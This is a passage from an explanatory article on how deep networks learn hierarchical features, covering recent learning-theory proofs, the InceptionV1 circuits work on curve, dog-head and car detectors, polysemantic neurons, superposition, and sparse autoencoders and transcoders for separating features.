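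This is the clearest evidence for treating the two claims separately. Gradient descent did not find the layered solution once low-level groups stopped predicting the label, even though that solution still existed and the network's layers still matched it.

### What the 2026 proofs establish

Cagnetta and colleagues supported their formula with experiments and an approximate calculation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved the part for deep networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that a convolutional network with L layers can learn the random hierarchy model by gradient descent from a number of examples that grows roughly as m^L.

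The method trains one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. Each layer learns to predict the final label using only the first group of symbols at its level. For the lowest layer, this group is two symbols, which are weak evidence of whether the string is a car, but the layer just has to learn the probability of each label, such as 13% car and 7% boat. Synonyms have identical lists of probabilities, so the list can stand in for the hidden feature. The next layer takes these lists as its input and repeats the process.

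Small errors in the lists could build up from layer to layer. Ren and colleagues prevent this with a fixed random function between the layers, which maps nearly identical lists to nearly the same vector and clearly different lists to nearly perpendicular vectors. The lowest layer needs the most data because it is furthest from the label. In the example, the main factor in the data requirement is 1,000 for the lowest layer, 100 for the middle layer and 10 for the top layer. A training set large enough for the lowest layer is therefore more than enough for the others, which fits the experimental finding that all the levels appear at the same training-set size.

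The theorem has several conditions:

- The designer knows s and lines the network up with the groups.
- No group is too rare.
- Groups that are not synonyms differ by at least a minimum amount in their class probabilities. Ren and colleagues show that random rules are very likely to satisfy this, provided the first symbol of each group is evenly distributed.

The bound is also a better guide to how the required number of examples grows than to the number itself. For the eight-symbol example, m^L is 1,000, and the bound multiplies this by v²m²sL, which is 60,000. That gives 60 million examples, before the remaining constants and logarithms, but networks learn the task from about 10,000. The theorem covers only deep networks, and the claim that shallow ones need exponentially more examples remains a conjecture.

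In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) instead assumes that every training example comes with all of its labels, but the network needs no advance knowledge of the hierarchy. The simplest labels, such as "curved line" or "dark region", are simple functions of the input. Higher-level labels are simple functions of the ones below, as "car" might be of "wheel" and "window". A simple function here checks whether a low-degree polynomial is positive or negative.

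Daniely studied residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Training again proceeds one layer at a time. The first layer learns the simplest labels, but its outputs may be too weak, such as 0.3 for "wheel" when the correct value is 1. A rule for cars that works on exact values of 1 and −1 may fail on such outputs, much as the corner detector failed on weakened edges. The next layers therefore move these outputs closer to 1 or −1 before the network learns the next level of labels. The proof shows that this is possible using the function 1.5x − 0.5x³, which, applied repeatedly, takes 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.87, then to 0.98.

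The sharpening takes many layers. Even with the most favourable constants, Daniely's theorem requires more than 1,500 layers to learn a three-level hierarchy from a million examples, though Daniely expects that the bounds are far from optimal.

Any computation that a circuit of reasonable size can carry out becomes learnable with the right set of intermediate labels. This includes cryptographic functions, which are probably impossible to learn from their final outputs alone.

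Whether this explains real deep learning depends on how many intermediate labels real data contain. Daniely argues that people supply very many. Someone who can't explain how they recognise a car can still point out its wheels, windows and dark areas, and the internet holds a huge number of these descriptions. Daniely also models a teacher's brain as a circuit and each label as a majority vote among randomly chosen neurons. In this model, a learnable hierarchy almost certainly exists if there are enough labels.

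But image data sets usually give each photograph only one label, as Daniely acknowledges. Other algorithms can learn these hierarchies from single labels, but it is an open problem whether gradient descent on a neural network can. The theorem therefore fits models trained on rich descriptions better than it fits a classifier like InceptionV1, whose training labels did not mark the curves in each photograph. The proof by Ren and colleagues is closer to ordinary practice in that it uses only the final label, but it assumes a rigid and partly known hierarchy.

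### A new signal at each layer

Both proofs rely on each layer finding something that predicts the label, which makes the next useful feature easier to find. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) turns this pattern into a procedure that runs on real images.

Suppose the label y is +1 for a vehicle and −1 for an animal, with equal numbers of each, and z is the list of activations in the current layer. The procedure looks for a direction v, of length 1, that maximises

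| average of y × (v · z)² |

This score is large when the squared response along v is, on average, much stronger for one class than for the other. A direction whose squared response averages 4 on vehicles and 1 on animals scores (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and a direction that responds equally to both classes scores zero. Because the response is squared, an edge counts whichever side of it is bright.

The procedure keeps the highest-scoring directions, along with one that captures any linear correlation. It then mixes them at random, applies a function like ReLU, and uses the result as the next layer's z. After the last layer, it fits a linear classifier. Dandi and colleagues derived these steps from gradient descent. They showed that when the initial weights are tiny, and much smaller in the upper layers than in the lower ones, the first steps of training amplify the same directions.

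Two switches, each coded as +1 or −1, illustrate what "low-degree" means here. Neither switch alone predicts whether the two match, but the square of their sum does, since it is 4 when they match and 0 when they differ. A second-order search would find this signal. If there are four switches and the label is whether an odd or even number of them are on, the square of any weighted sum of the switches has zero correlation with the label, and the search fails at the first layer. Dandi and colleagues conclude that depth helps with hierarchies in which each step exposes a simple, detectable signal for the next, not with layered functions in general.

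Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, estimate how many training examples this could save. Their inputs are lists of d random numbers. The label depends on a quadratic function of hidden features that are themselves quadratic in the input, so in the simplest case it is a fourth-degree function of the input. A method with fixed features needs about d^4 examples, while one that first recovers the hidden features should need about d^2.5 if there are √d of them. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. Simulations with d up to 140 agree with the d^2.5 estimate, but the paper's November 2026 revision treats the key step, recovering the hidden features from data, as a conjecture.

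Dandi and colleagues tested their procedure on the photographs in CIFAR-10, sorted into animals and vehicles. Without backpropagation, the first layer of the convolutional version learned a colour detector and several edge and contrast detectors, much like those in ordinary networks. Features in later layers responded to more structured patterns. For a fully connected version, Dandi and colleagues also predicted how many photographs each feature would need before it stood out from chance, and individual features emerged at close to the predicted numbers.

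The match with ordinary training was only partial. The procedure equalled or beat gradient descent with few examples or few training steps, but gradient descent overtook it with more of both. When Dandi and colleagues trained a four-layer network one layer at a time, each layer's main features moved towards the predicted ones during that layer's training. These distinct steps disappeared when they trained all the layers together, as is normal. The theory therefore seems to describe the early discovery of features better than the finished network.

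### From synthetic hierarchies to photographs

Cagnetta and colleagues roughly checked their formula on CIFAR-10. They assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, which gives an estimate of about 1,000 to 30,000 images, comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support because they chose plausible values instead of measuring them. A fourth level with 15 synonyms would raise the estimate to about 500,000 images.

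The Random Hierarchy Model also leaves out much of what makes photographs difficult. Its parts never move from their assigned positions. No group of symbols is ambiguous, whereas a dark disc in a photograph could be a wheel or a dinner plate. All synonyms are equally common, and the rules contain no errors. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding noise and unequal frequencies as extensions.

The random choice of rules matters most, because it makes some groups more common in some classes by luck, and learning starts from these correlations. This argument does not apply to photographs, so experiments must determine whether their low-level features predict the label. The edge and colour detectors from CIFAR-10 suggest that they do, at least for a distinction as broad as animals and vehicles. Low-level features may predict finer distinctions less well.

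A signal's strength also affects how much data a network needs to learn it. Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, studied a similar hierarchy with random numbers as inputs, in which the hidden features differ in their influence on the label. They proved that their layer-by-layer algorithm recovers a feature of strength a once the number of examples passes a threshold proportional to 1/a². A feature half as strong therefore needs four times as much data, so the algorithm recovers the strong features first as the data set grows. This result is about the amount of data in a synthetic task, and it doesn't establish the order in which an ImageNet network learns simple and complex features.

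These results suggest an explanation for some failures of trained networks, though this is an inference, not proved in the papers. In the Random Hierarchy Model, learning starts from correlations between low-level features and labels, which are reliable because the same rules generate the training and test strings. In real photographs, some of the strongest low-level correlations may be spurious.

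Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of sea turtles and 500 of tortoises. A patch of blue water appears in 450 of the turtle photographs and 50 of the tortoise ones, and a certain shell marking appears in 300 and 100. For the turtle class, the bracket of the one-step formula is then 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 for the water and 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 for the marking. The first training step would therefore change the response to water twice as much as the response to the marking. The formula doesn't take into account whether a patch belongs to the animal. Later training could correct the imbalance, but only if the data contained enough turtles out of the water, or tortoises near it, to make the marking the better guide.

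## How InceptionV1 builds curves, dog heads and cars

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked inside an eight-layer ImageNet classifier to see which intermediate features it had learned, something theory can only suggest. They picked one strong activation, set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. Max pooling has no exact inverse, so they recorded which position had supplied each maximum and put the value back there. The result is a rough picture of what in the photograph caused the activation. For each feature map they examined, they made nine such pictures from the patches that activated it most.

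Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had features for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had features for whole objects, such as keyboards, in a range of poses. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

One feature map in layer 5 responded to image patches that seemed to have little in common, but visualizing it showed that it was detecting the grass behind the objects. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the output changed. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in layer 5 responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. The strongest activation therefore doesn't reliably show which part of an image the classifier depends on.

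Such pictures show what activates a feature, but not how the layer below produces it. In 2020, Olah and colleagues tried to work this out from the weights of InceptionV1, which has about 10,000 neurons if each feature map counts as one. Distill, the online journal that published their series of articles, called it early-stage exploratory research.

Interpreting a weight requires knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to. This is easy in the first layer, because the inputs are colours. In higher layers, the team had to identify the features before they could interpret the connections. InceptionV1 begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by mixed3a and mixed3b, then mixed4a to mixed4e, and finally mixed5a and mixed5b.

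### Curves

Layer mixed3b contains ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from earlier in the network.

A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. If the two are tuned to the same orientation, the large positive weights form an arc, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. The early detector then excites the later one when it detects short pieces of curve tangent to the arc at these positions. If the early detector is tuned to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are larger on the side of the arc where the two align better.

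Suppose the arc covers five places in the grid. The weight at each place is 1 for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposite one, and the bias is −2. Three inputs then give:

- A clean arc, with a matching detection of 0.8 at every place: 4 − 2 = 2.
- A nearly straight line, with a matching detection at only two places: 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero.
- A busy texture, with short curves of both orientations at every place: 4 − 4 − 2 = −2, which also becomes zero.

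Without the negative weights, the texture would activate this neuron as strongly as the arc does.

The real grids are slightly simplified too. In this part of InceptionV1, one small convolution compresses the list of features and a second one combines them across positions, with a ReLU in between. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU.

In the next layer, the curve detectors contribute to detectors for more complex shapes and for three-dimensional curvature.

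### Dog heads

ImageNet has about a hundred categories of dog, and InceptionV1 devotes many neurons to them. One group recognises dog heads facing left or right, using a circuit that spans four layers. Over three of these layers, each direction has its own pathway, and the two mirrored pathways inhibit each other. A later neuron takes positive input from both, so it responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

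In a simplified version, let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place:

left = ReLU(L − R), right = ReLU(R − L), head = left + right

A clear left-facing head with L = 2 and R = 0.5 gives 1.5, and its mirror image gives the same. A jumble of eyes, fur and snout that supports both directions equally gives zero. A neuron that only added L and R would respond more strongly to the jumble than to the real head. Hinton feared that pooling would cause this failure, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had produced a circuit that avoids it. The real circuit is less strict than this version because detections of some head parts also reach the later neurons by more direct routes.

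The layout of the weights fits this account. Neurons that detect a head with a neck have positive weights for the head only on the side where the head should be. In the neuron that joins the pathways, the positive regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, which lets the snouts meet at the same point.

The team also tested the circuit by removing its right-facing head-and-neck detector. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that the network then misclassified animals facing right, as expected from the circuit. The slides give no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

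### Cars

The car neuron that combines windows above with wheels below is in mixed4c. In the next layer, where Olah and colleagues expected another car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which is a case of superposition.

InceptionV1 separates cars from dogs in mixed4c and only later puts them into the same neurons. This rules out the explanation that neurons have mixed meanings because the network cannot tell the two things apart.

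### Seven tests for a curve detector

Olah and colleagues used seven tests to check that the curve detectors really detect curves. The tests differ in what they can establish.

| Test | What the team did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Changed an image step by step to raise the activation | Causal, but only for extreme images |
| Dataset examples | Collected ImageNet patches that activate the neuron | Correlational |
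| Synthetic images | Drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | Causal for the properties they varied |
| Joint tuning | Rotated patches that activate one detector and recorded the whole family | Causal for rotation |
| Implementation | Read the weights coming into the neuron | Mechanism, read without intervening |
| Use | Read the weights going out to later neurons | Mechanism, read without intervening |
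| Handwritten weights | Built a curve detector by hand and compared its responses | Shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient |

Feature visualisation uses the same gradients as training, but changes the image and leaves the weights alone. It starts from random noise x and repeats

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where a is the neuron's activation and η the step size. Everything that appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. Photographs can't provide this assurance, because a neuron that fires on clocks might be responding to the round rim, the numerals or the hands.

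Optimising an image only to activate a neuron produces noisy patterns that activate it strongly but look like nothing in particular. *Feature Visualization* (2017) links these patterns to adversarial examples and suggests that strided convolutions and pooling may be partly responsible. The usual remedies are to penalise fine detail, to shift or rotate the image slightly before each step, or to keep the image close to a learned model of real photographs. Using a learned model gives the most realistic results but makes it hard to tell whether a detail came from the neuron or the model.

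Dataset examples cannot show whether a feature causes a neuron to fire or only accompanies the cause, but they do show how the neuron behaves on ordinary images, including those that activate it weakly. For one curve detector, a member of the team sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from curves, but strong activations were rare. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors, including curves too faint to notice, and to misfires on noisy images.

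Synthetic images and rotation give the experimenter more control over the input. The curve detectors responded to drawn curves near their preferred orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the team rotated a patch that activated one detector, that detector's response faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond.

As a last test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built the detectors from scratch in *Curve Circuits*. A short Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, from simple edges up to curves. The team then compared the handwritten detectors with the originals on drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The handwritten detectors approximated the originals' responses but lacked their tolerance for different colours and textures. The reconstruction thus accounts for the geometry of curve detection, but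 not for everything the trained neurons do.

None of the seven tests shows that InceptionV1's final label depends on the curve detectors. Reading the outgoing weights comes closest, but a connection can exist without affecting the label much. Barez and colleagues use a strict definition of a feature, which requires it to affect the model's behaviour. By that definition, removing the dog-head neuron gives better evidence than anything in the table.

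### Why these weights were readable

Layer mixed3a has 256 neurons, so a curve detector that reads a 5 × 5 grid from each has 6,400 weights. Nobody could make sense of that many unrelated numbers, but four properties make these weights easier to interpret.

Few inputs are strong, and most of the large weights come from early curve and line detectors. Someone can therefore describe the main calculation after looking at a small share of the 256 grids.

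The spatial layout of the 25 numbers in a grid makes them easier to read, because they form a picture, such as an arc or a band of windows above a band of wheels. Convolution also helps, because without shared weights researchers would have had to study thousands of copies of each detector.

**Families.** Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that many neurons are rotated, mirrored, rescaled or recoloured copies of one another, and that the weights between them follow the same symmetry:

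W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here T turns a feature into its transformed copy, for example by rotating it through 90 degrees. For curves, the grid of weights rotates as well. If ten early detectors feed ten later ones, there are 100 grids to read. If each grid depends only on the angle between the two orientations, ten of them determine the other 90. But in practice, some families have a member missing, and a neuron may be connected slightly differently from others in its family. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later found that some of the missing curve detectors exist as combinations of neurons.

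If an input neuron responds only to curves, its weight shows how curves affect the next neuron. If it also responds to four other things, the same weight applies to all five.

The same properties helped the team understand an unexpected feature. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) traces them to two groups of neurons in the layer below, one for fine patterns and one for smooth patterns. On one side, each detector has positive weights for fine patterns and negative weights for smooth ones. On the other side, the signs are reversed. Rotating this arrangement gives the rest of the family.

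The outgoing weights show how later neurons use the feature. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of them respond about equally whichever side is blurred, which suits a boundary detector because an object can be sharper or blurrier than its background.

### Objections and answers

The published circuits are selected examples. In the article on families, Olah and colleagues say they chose curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the pattern easy to see. Their best response to concerns about selection is the share of the network they understood. By mid-2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, the team understood about 2,150 of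 the remaining 9,000, or roughly a quarter. So the claim that most neurons are understandable had good support in the early layers and much less in the layers that detect heads and cars. The figures also depend on the team's own judgement of when they understood a neuron.

Olah and colleagues partly tested that judgement by training a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. The same families would have been unlikely to appear if the researchers had only imagined them.

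The small weights are harder to explain. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many of the small weights in each curve detector. They saw no sign that anything besides curves makes the detectors fire, but small weights can add up. Suppose 200 of the 6,400 weights are 0.5 and the other 6,200 are 0.01. If all the inputs equal 1, the large weights contribute 100 and the small ones 62. Real small weights have mixed signs and many of their inputs are zero, so their contributions usually cancel or drop out, but whether this happens on every image needs to be measured.

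The handwritten detectors work without copying the small weights, which suggests that those weights may not matter much. But the detectors handle colours and textures poorly, so the small weights may still matter.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) measures this problem in vision transformers. It extracts circuits made of a limited number of features and tests them on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. In a standard vision transformer, the circuits accounted for 94% of the score for the correct class, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. Removing a circuit's features from one layer reduced its features in later layers by only 55% on average. A circuit can therefore reproduce the output well while leaving out much of what drives its own features.

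The Circuits work was also slow, and the team spent months on curve detectors that they had expected to take a week. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes this kind of manual analysis as impractical for large models, and recent methods extract circuits automatically. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) recovers the connections that a vision transformer uses to recognise a particular class. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) returns to the original aim of reading concepts and their connections from the weights, without relying on any particular image.

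#### Do other networks learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim they call universality. In 2020 they described their evidence as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet-50, and had seen some low-level features recur in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

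Neurons in two networks can have similar activations but detect different features. For example, a fur detector in one network and a dog detector in another will fire on many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues therefore also require the weights between matching features to match across networks.

The high-low frequency detectors partly meet it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* finds that AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a version of ResNet-50 build these detectors the same way InceptionV1 does, with one component for fine patterns and one for smooth patterns on opposite sides. In each network where the paper locates them, the detectors also appear between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers.

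These networks are all convolutional, so their architecture might explain the resemblance. But *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also reports curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer. Each detector responds to a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. The evidence for universality is now fairly good for curves and other simple features, but nobody has traced a dog-head or car circuit through several networks in the same detail.

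#### Object or texture?

Neuron 409 in mixed4b fires on photographs of dogs' heads. Olah asked whether it might instead be detecting snouts, with a large receptive field, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualisation produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which he took as evidence that the neuron detects heads.

A neuron in mixed4a seems to respond to the texture of fur rather than to the tops of dogs' heads. Its visualisation contained two eyes and curved edges, so it first appeared to detect heads. *Feature Visualization* reports that when the visualisation procedure had to produce several distinct images, some had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. The neuron also fired on a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

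Researchers disagree about how far to trust feature visualisations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified InceptionV1 so that feature visualisation gave the wrong picture for every neuron in the last layer. For example, the picture for a neuron that responded to feathers in photographs could show a doughnut. They did this by adding a small classifier that distinguished photographs from artificial images and switched the neuron's input accordingly. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

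Geirhos and colleagues also tested the original, unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a cat visualisation were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as to those for photographs of unrelated things. Similarity rose only in the last third. They recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

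This is a serious objection to relying on the images alone, especially for high-level neurons. It is a weaker objection to the curve detectors, because drawn curves, rotated photographs and the weights all support the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues also tested only last-layer neurons, whose visualisations have to pass through the whole network. The evidence for neuron 409 is weaker. Olah and colleagues suggest photographing a 3D model of a dog's head from many angles. A model with the wrong fur, or with the right fur and no face, would distinguish between the explanations.

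The weights provide some of the missing evidence for dog heads in general. They encode a rule that places the head on one particular side of the neck, which a texture detector would not need. This shows that InceptionV1 computes some arrangements of parts, but not how much its final answers depend on them compared with texture.

### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons can't be analysed this way. *Feature Visualization* reported in 2017 that neuron 55 in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues later described its triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and called such neurons polysemantic. They looked for a feature common to all three and found none. The visualisations clearly showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts.

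A neuron can respond to several things without being polysemantic. The dog-head neuron responds to two poses of one object, and another neuron responds to sombreros and satellite dishes, which have similar shapes. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, neurons with unrelated triggers start to appear in mixed4d. The car feature also spreads into the dog neurons in this layer. By mixed5b, the last of these layers, most visualisations are collages that don't correspond to any clear idea.

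Polysemantic neurons undermine the method because a weight between two of them can connect many pairs of meanings. If each neuron has five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships. A positive weight from neuron 55 to a later car detector may exist because neuron 55 responds to car fronts. But neuron 55 also responds to cat faces, so they would add to the evidence for a car too, unless other weights cancel the effect.

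## Separating features that share neurons

One weight between polysemantic neurons can represent many relationships, so researchers have to find the features behind the neurons before they can read a circuit. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" InceptionV1 into a larger network in which every neuron has one meaning. That requires knowing how a layer represents several features with the same neurons.

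Language models have the same problem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites a small language model in which the average neuron responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns. It also cites experiments in which small combinations of polysemantic neurons picked out single concepts cleanly.

Features can share neurons without interfering with each other. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores "car" as the direction (0.7, 0.7) and "dog" as (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so a later layer can recover each feature exactly. If the layer also stores a third feature, the three directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap. Storing more features than there are neurons is called superposition.

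### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features through a layer with too few neurons and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, most of them zero, and h is the shorter list of activations. Each column of W, written W_i, is the direction that stores feature i. Putting the first line into the second gives the recovered value of one feature:

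x′_i = ReLU( |W_i|² x_i + Σ_(j≠i) (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

The dot product W_i · W_j is the interference between features i and j. It is zero if their directions are at right angles. Otherwise, feature j changes the recovered value of feature i even when feature i is absent.

The smallest case has two features and one neuron, with a weight of 1 for "car" and −1 for "dog". With no bias, three inputs give:

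| Input | Activation h | Recovered car | Recovered dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dog at 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

One neuron can therefore store two features perfectly, as long as they don't appear together. ReLU makes this possible by turning the negative interference into zero. Without it, a "car" value of 0.8 would also produce a "dog" value of −0.8. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained without a ReLU never stored more features than they had neurons.

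Sharing a neuron causes little error when features are rare. Suppose each of the two features is present independently with probability p, at a strength anywhere between 0 and 1. If the network leaves out dogs, its average squared error is p/3. If it stores both features on the one neuron, the error is p²/3, because mistakes occur only when both are present. Sharing therefore makes the error 20 times smaller when each feature is present 5% of the time, but has no advantage when both are always present.

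Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in training. When features were frequent, the networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, often in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, like the car and dog here. Five features, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. If the directions have length 1, neighbours in the pentagon have a dot product of 0.31 and the other pairs have one of −0.81. ReLU removes the negative interference, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive interference.

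Olah and colleagues point out that the number of directions almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so larger layers have room for far more features.

This explanation fits the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog neurons, since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same part of a photograph. But the features in the toy models are independent and equally rare, unlike wheels and windows. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks. They also found preliminary evidence that interference may be linked to adversarial examples.

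### Finding the directions

In the toy model, the researchers choose the features. In a real network, they have only the activations and must work backwards to the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

ĥ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i, with f_i = ReLU(e_i · h + c_i)

Here d_i is a direction in the dictionary, and f_i is how strongly feature i is present. Training adjusts all of these except h to minimise

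‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than neurons could reproduce the activations perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless.

The penalty also makes the estimated feature strengths too low. If a single feature of true strength a is present, and its direction has length 1, the loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and a strength of 0.1 becomes 0. Many newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest features for each input.

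Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, including mixed3b, whose family of curve detectors has gaps at some orientations. The autoencoder for the part of mixed3b that contains most of the curve detectors had eight times as many features as neurons. Some of its features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to the missing orientations. Gorton confirmed this with the Circuits team's test, which measures responses to drawn curves of many orientations and radii.

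The dictionary also split up neurons with mixed meanings. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries, but more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a fur-boundary detector with the same orientation.

Another neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder found a feature for each curve, but also a third feature for both together. When Gorton trained two more autoencoders with larger sparsity penalties, the combined feature became weaker and the separate ones stronger. So the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Even with the same settings, the loss does not guarantee that training runs from different random starts will find the same dictionary.

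A larger dictionary doesn't always supply more usable features. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained related dictionaries of three sizes and found that size strongly affected the share of "dead" features, which almost never activate. This share was also much higher in layer 3 than in layer 15.

Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a survey of the network. InceptionV1's later layers consist of parallel branches with grids of different sizes, and Gorton trained the mixed3b dictionary only on the 5 × 5 branch, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. But a later dictionary for the whole layer showed that even the feature most specialised to the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Many features were spread across several branches, so a dictionary for one branch misses part of them.

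Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. Similar features tended to appear in branches of the same grid size from one layer to the next. In one example, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, then to features for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. All of these features rely most heavily on the 5 × 5 branches.

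Bozoukov calls this "cross layer superposition", meaning that a feature is spread over several layers, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Two similar features in neighbouring layers could be one feature stored in both, or an early feature and a later one built from it. Separate dictionaries can't distinguish these cases, because each describes only its own layer.

### Connecting the layers

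In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis estimate the connections from example images. They divide images of one class into regions that have similar activations in a given layer, then group similar regions from different images into concepts, such as "wheel" or "asphalt". For each concept in an earlier layer, they find the direction that separates its regions from random images, and use that direction to measure the concept's contribution to concepts in later layers.

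For the class "tow truck" in VGG16, wheels and regions of asphalt in layer 8 contribute to a "wheel on the road" concept in layer 9. In the last convolutional layer, the trucks and a background concept that includes roads, trees and people strongly influence the final label. The method doesn't require each concept to have its own neuron. It measures how concepts affect one another on a set of images, but doesn't give the calculation that connects them.

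That calculation is hard to extract even with a good dictionary at each end. Suppose a neuron between two layers computes ReLU(wheel + window − 1). If a window is fully present, raising "wheel" from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by 0.5. If there is no window, the same change has no effect. So the connection from "wheel" to the next layer has no fixed strength. In a real network, the signal passes through thousands of such neurons, most of them polysemantic.

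A transcoder replaces these neurons instead of describing the activations on either side. It takes the same input as a block of the network and learns to predict the block's output through a large set of sparse features:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

The loss compares this prediction with the real block's output, and either a penalty or a limit of k active features keeps z sparse. Each feature has an encoder direction e, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the output.

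Transformers make these features easy to connect. Their residual connections add each block's output to a running total, which later blocks receive as input. The direct contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t, before t's threshold, is then

z_s × (d_s · e_t)

If a snout feature has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the snout feature adds 0.6 to the total for "dog head". Only the activation changes from image to image, because the dot product is fixed after training. Features can also affect each other through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Researchers usually fix the attention pattern and the network's rescaling steps at their values for the input they are studying.

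An ordinary transcoder covers one block. If a network builds up the same feature over four blocks, the four transcoders may each contain a copy, and the circuit looks like a chain of near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues often saw such duplicates among visual features. A cross-layer transcoder avoids them by letting a feature contribute to the output of its own block and all later ones:

ŷ_j = Σ_(i≤j) z_i W_dec(i→j)

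where ŷ_j is the predicted output of block j, z_i is the list of features from block i, and W_dec(i→j) holds their contributions to block j. A single feature can then stand for the whole chain.

### Tracing individual answers

Researchers can use transcoders to draw an attribution graph for a particular input. Its nodes are the active features, and each connection shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the final answer.

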